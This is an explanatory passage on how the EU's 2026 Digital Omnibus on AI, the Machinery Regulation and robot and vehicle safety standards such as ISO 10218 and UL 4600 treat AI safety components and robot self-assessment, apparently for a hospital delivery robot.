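The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", has been in force since July 27, 2026. It moved their start date to August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI in regulated products and to December 2, 2027, for other high-risk uses. It also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly explains that the Machinery Regulation will reflect those requirements instead. The European Commission must add them through further legal acts that apply by August 2, 2028.

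Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal of machinery concerning because AI increasingly does work that mechanical safeguards or human judgment used to do. But the Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether workers lose anything depends on how the Commission writes the new requirements. Technical standards are also behind schedule. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonized standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards where these exist.

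The Omnibus also makes the purpose of a self-assessment legally important. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component, so a program that only predicts late parcels would be excluded. A program does count if the manufacturer intends it to prevent injuries or if its malfunction would endanger someone. A manufacturer that presents a detector to a hospital as a safety feature therefore can't easily tell the regulator that it is only a convenience.

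The AI Act's section on human oversight says that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and stop it. Competence reports could help with the first of these, but the Act doesn't require the system to estimate its own competence.

### Technical standards for robots and vehicles

ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, relies on measures such as protective stops, safe distances and limits on contact force. It doesn't require a robot to estimate whether it will succeed, and it doesn't cover delivery robots in hospitals. ISO 13482:2014, which covers personal care robots, doesn't depend on self-assessment either. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need power to keep their balance, such as humanoids.

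UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, leaves the most room for self-assessment. It was written mainly for self-driving vehicles and requires a safety case, along with measurements that show whether the claims still hold once the vehicle is in use. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology, so a developer could include self-assessment as one of the claims, and how much it counted would depend on the evidence. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding. The hospital could ask for a similar safety case when it buys the robot, but someone would first have to adapt the parts about roads and traffic to wards and corridors.
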